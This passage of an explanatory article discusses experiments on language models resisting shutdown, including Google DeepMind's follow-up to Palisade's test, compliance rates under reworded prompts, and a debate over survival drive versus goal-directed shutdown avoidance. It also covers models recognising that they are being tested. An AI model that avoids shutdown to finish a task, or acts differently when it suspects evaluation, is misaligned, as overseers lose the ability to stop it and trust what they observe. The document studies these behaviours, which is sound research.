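| With a statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
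| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown moved to after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the two versions with clear priorities, over 500 runs each. When 1,000 runs produce no failures, the bound for random samples puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that exact prompt.

Google DeepMind attributes the behaviour to ambiguity in the original instructions. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and hadn't said which mattered more. If the model had a strong drive to survive, the researchers argue, it should have resisted most when it learned it would be replaced. They don't rule out a weaker preference for survival, but they think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

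Some readers of the post disagreed. One argued that the model had recognised that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but that this reasoning was too weak to override an explicit order. Many goals give a model the same reason to avoid shutdown, so on this view the danger doesn't require a survival instinct. A developer can forbid one such behaviour in the prompt, but can't list them all. Another pointed out that the version with the warning was hardly ambiguous, yet the model still didn't comply in 16% of runs.

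One of the researchers replied that the results can be explained by a model avoiding shutdown to finish its assigned task, without it wanting to survive regardless of the task. The critic answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a task was exactly the behaviour that worried them.

The rates don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict all five. When the instructions give shutdown priority, they remove the confusion, and a goal-directed model follows them. When the shutdown comes after the task, neither explanation predicts resistance. The experiment is good evidence against a third explanation, that the model has a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but neither side was defending it.

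An edit can separate the two explanations only if they predict different results. The critic suggested adding only a general statement that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, and expected that this wouldn't stop the resistance. The researcher agreed, but thought the reason would be that the model still didn't know what the user intended, so that edit wouldn't separate the explanations either. Another reader proposed giving the model a goal through training instead of instructions, so that no second instruction would conflict with the shutdown. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

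The wording that achieved 100% both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems after the notice, so some of the rise from 84% may come from explaining how to comply.

Other clear wordings worked less well. Palisade had tried its own clarified instructions and still found some resistance. The two teams' rates aren't directly comparable, because Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it prevented the shutdown. But when Google DeepMind ran Palisade's wordings in its own version of the test, with its own definition of resistance, models still complied less often than they did with Google DeepMind's wordings. The researchers see this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. The 100% result therefore applies to a few particular prompts and doesn't show that any clear instruction will work.

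### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a credit model, a language model can sometimes detect that a situation is artificial and may behave differently as a result. Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Pro again to classify the agent's reasoning in the non-compliant runs. In 33% of those runs with the original instructions and 89% of those with the warning, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

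The results don't show that the warning made Gemini more suspicious. With the warning, 16% of runs were non-compliant, compared with 93% without it, so suspicious non-compliant runs made up about 14% of all runs with the warning and 31% without it. The researchers reported no figures for suspicion in the compliant runs, so nobody can tell whether suspicion made the model less likely to comply.

Aditya and Gerson did make that comparison for the email to investors. Kimi mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it warned investors about as often in those runs as in the others. The similar rates suggest that the suspicions it wrote down had little effect on its warnings, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers left the runs that mentioned a test out of their main analysis. In a 2026 audit of its models, Anthropic also chose its main case studies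 from transcripts in which the model hadn't mentioned being in an evaluation, and acknowledged that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Test recognition is a particular problem for prompt edits because an edit can make a prompt look more or less realistic. Suppose a researcher removes an ethical concern from a set of company documents and the rate of a behaviour falls by 20 percentage points. If the edited documents also look more like a test, that may explain some of the fall. As a partial check, the researcher can count how often the model mentions a test with each version.

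A more direct approach is to edit the prompt's realism and see whether the behaviour changes. In the *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* post, Samuel Marks, who supervised the work on CHIVE and co-wrote the study of hiring prompts, explains that this is difficult because researchers would need a convincing situation in which the model could, for example, kill somebody. Only then could they find out whether it holds back from serious harm just because it suspects a test. Marks is more hopeful about tools that read activations in cases like this than in CHIVE's test, because prompt edits work so poorly here. For the same reason, researchers could not easily check the tools' results.
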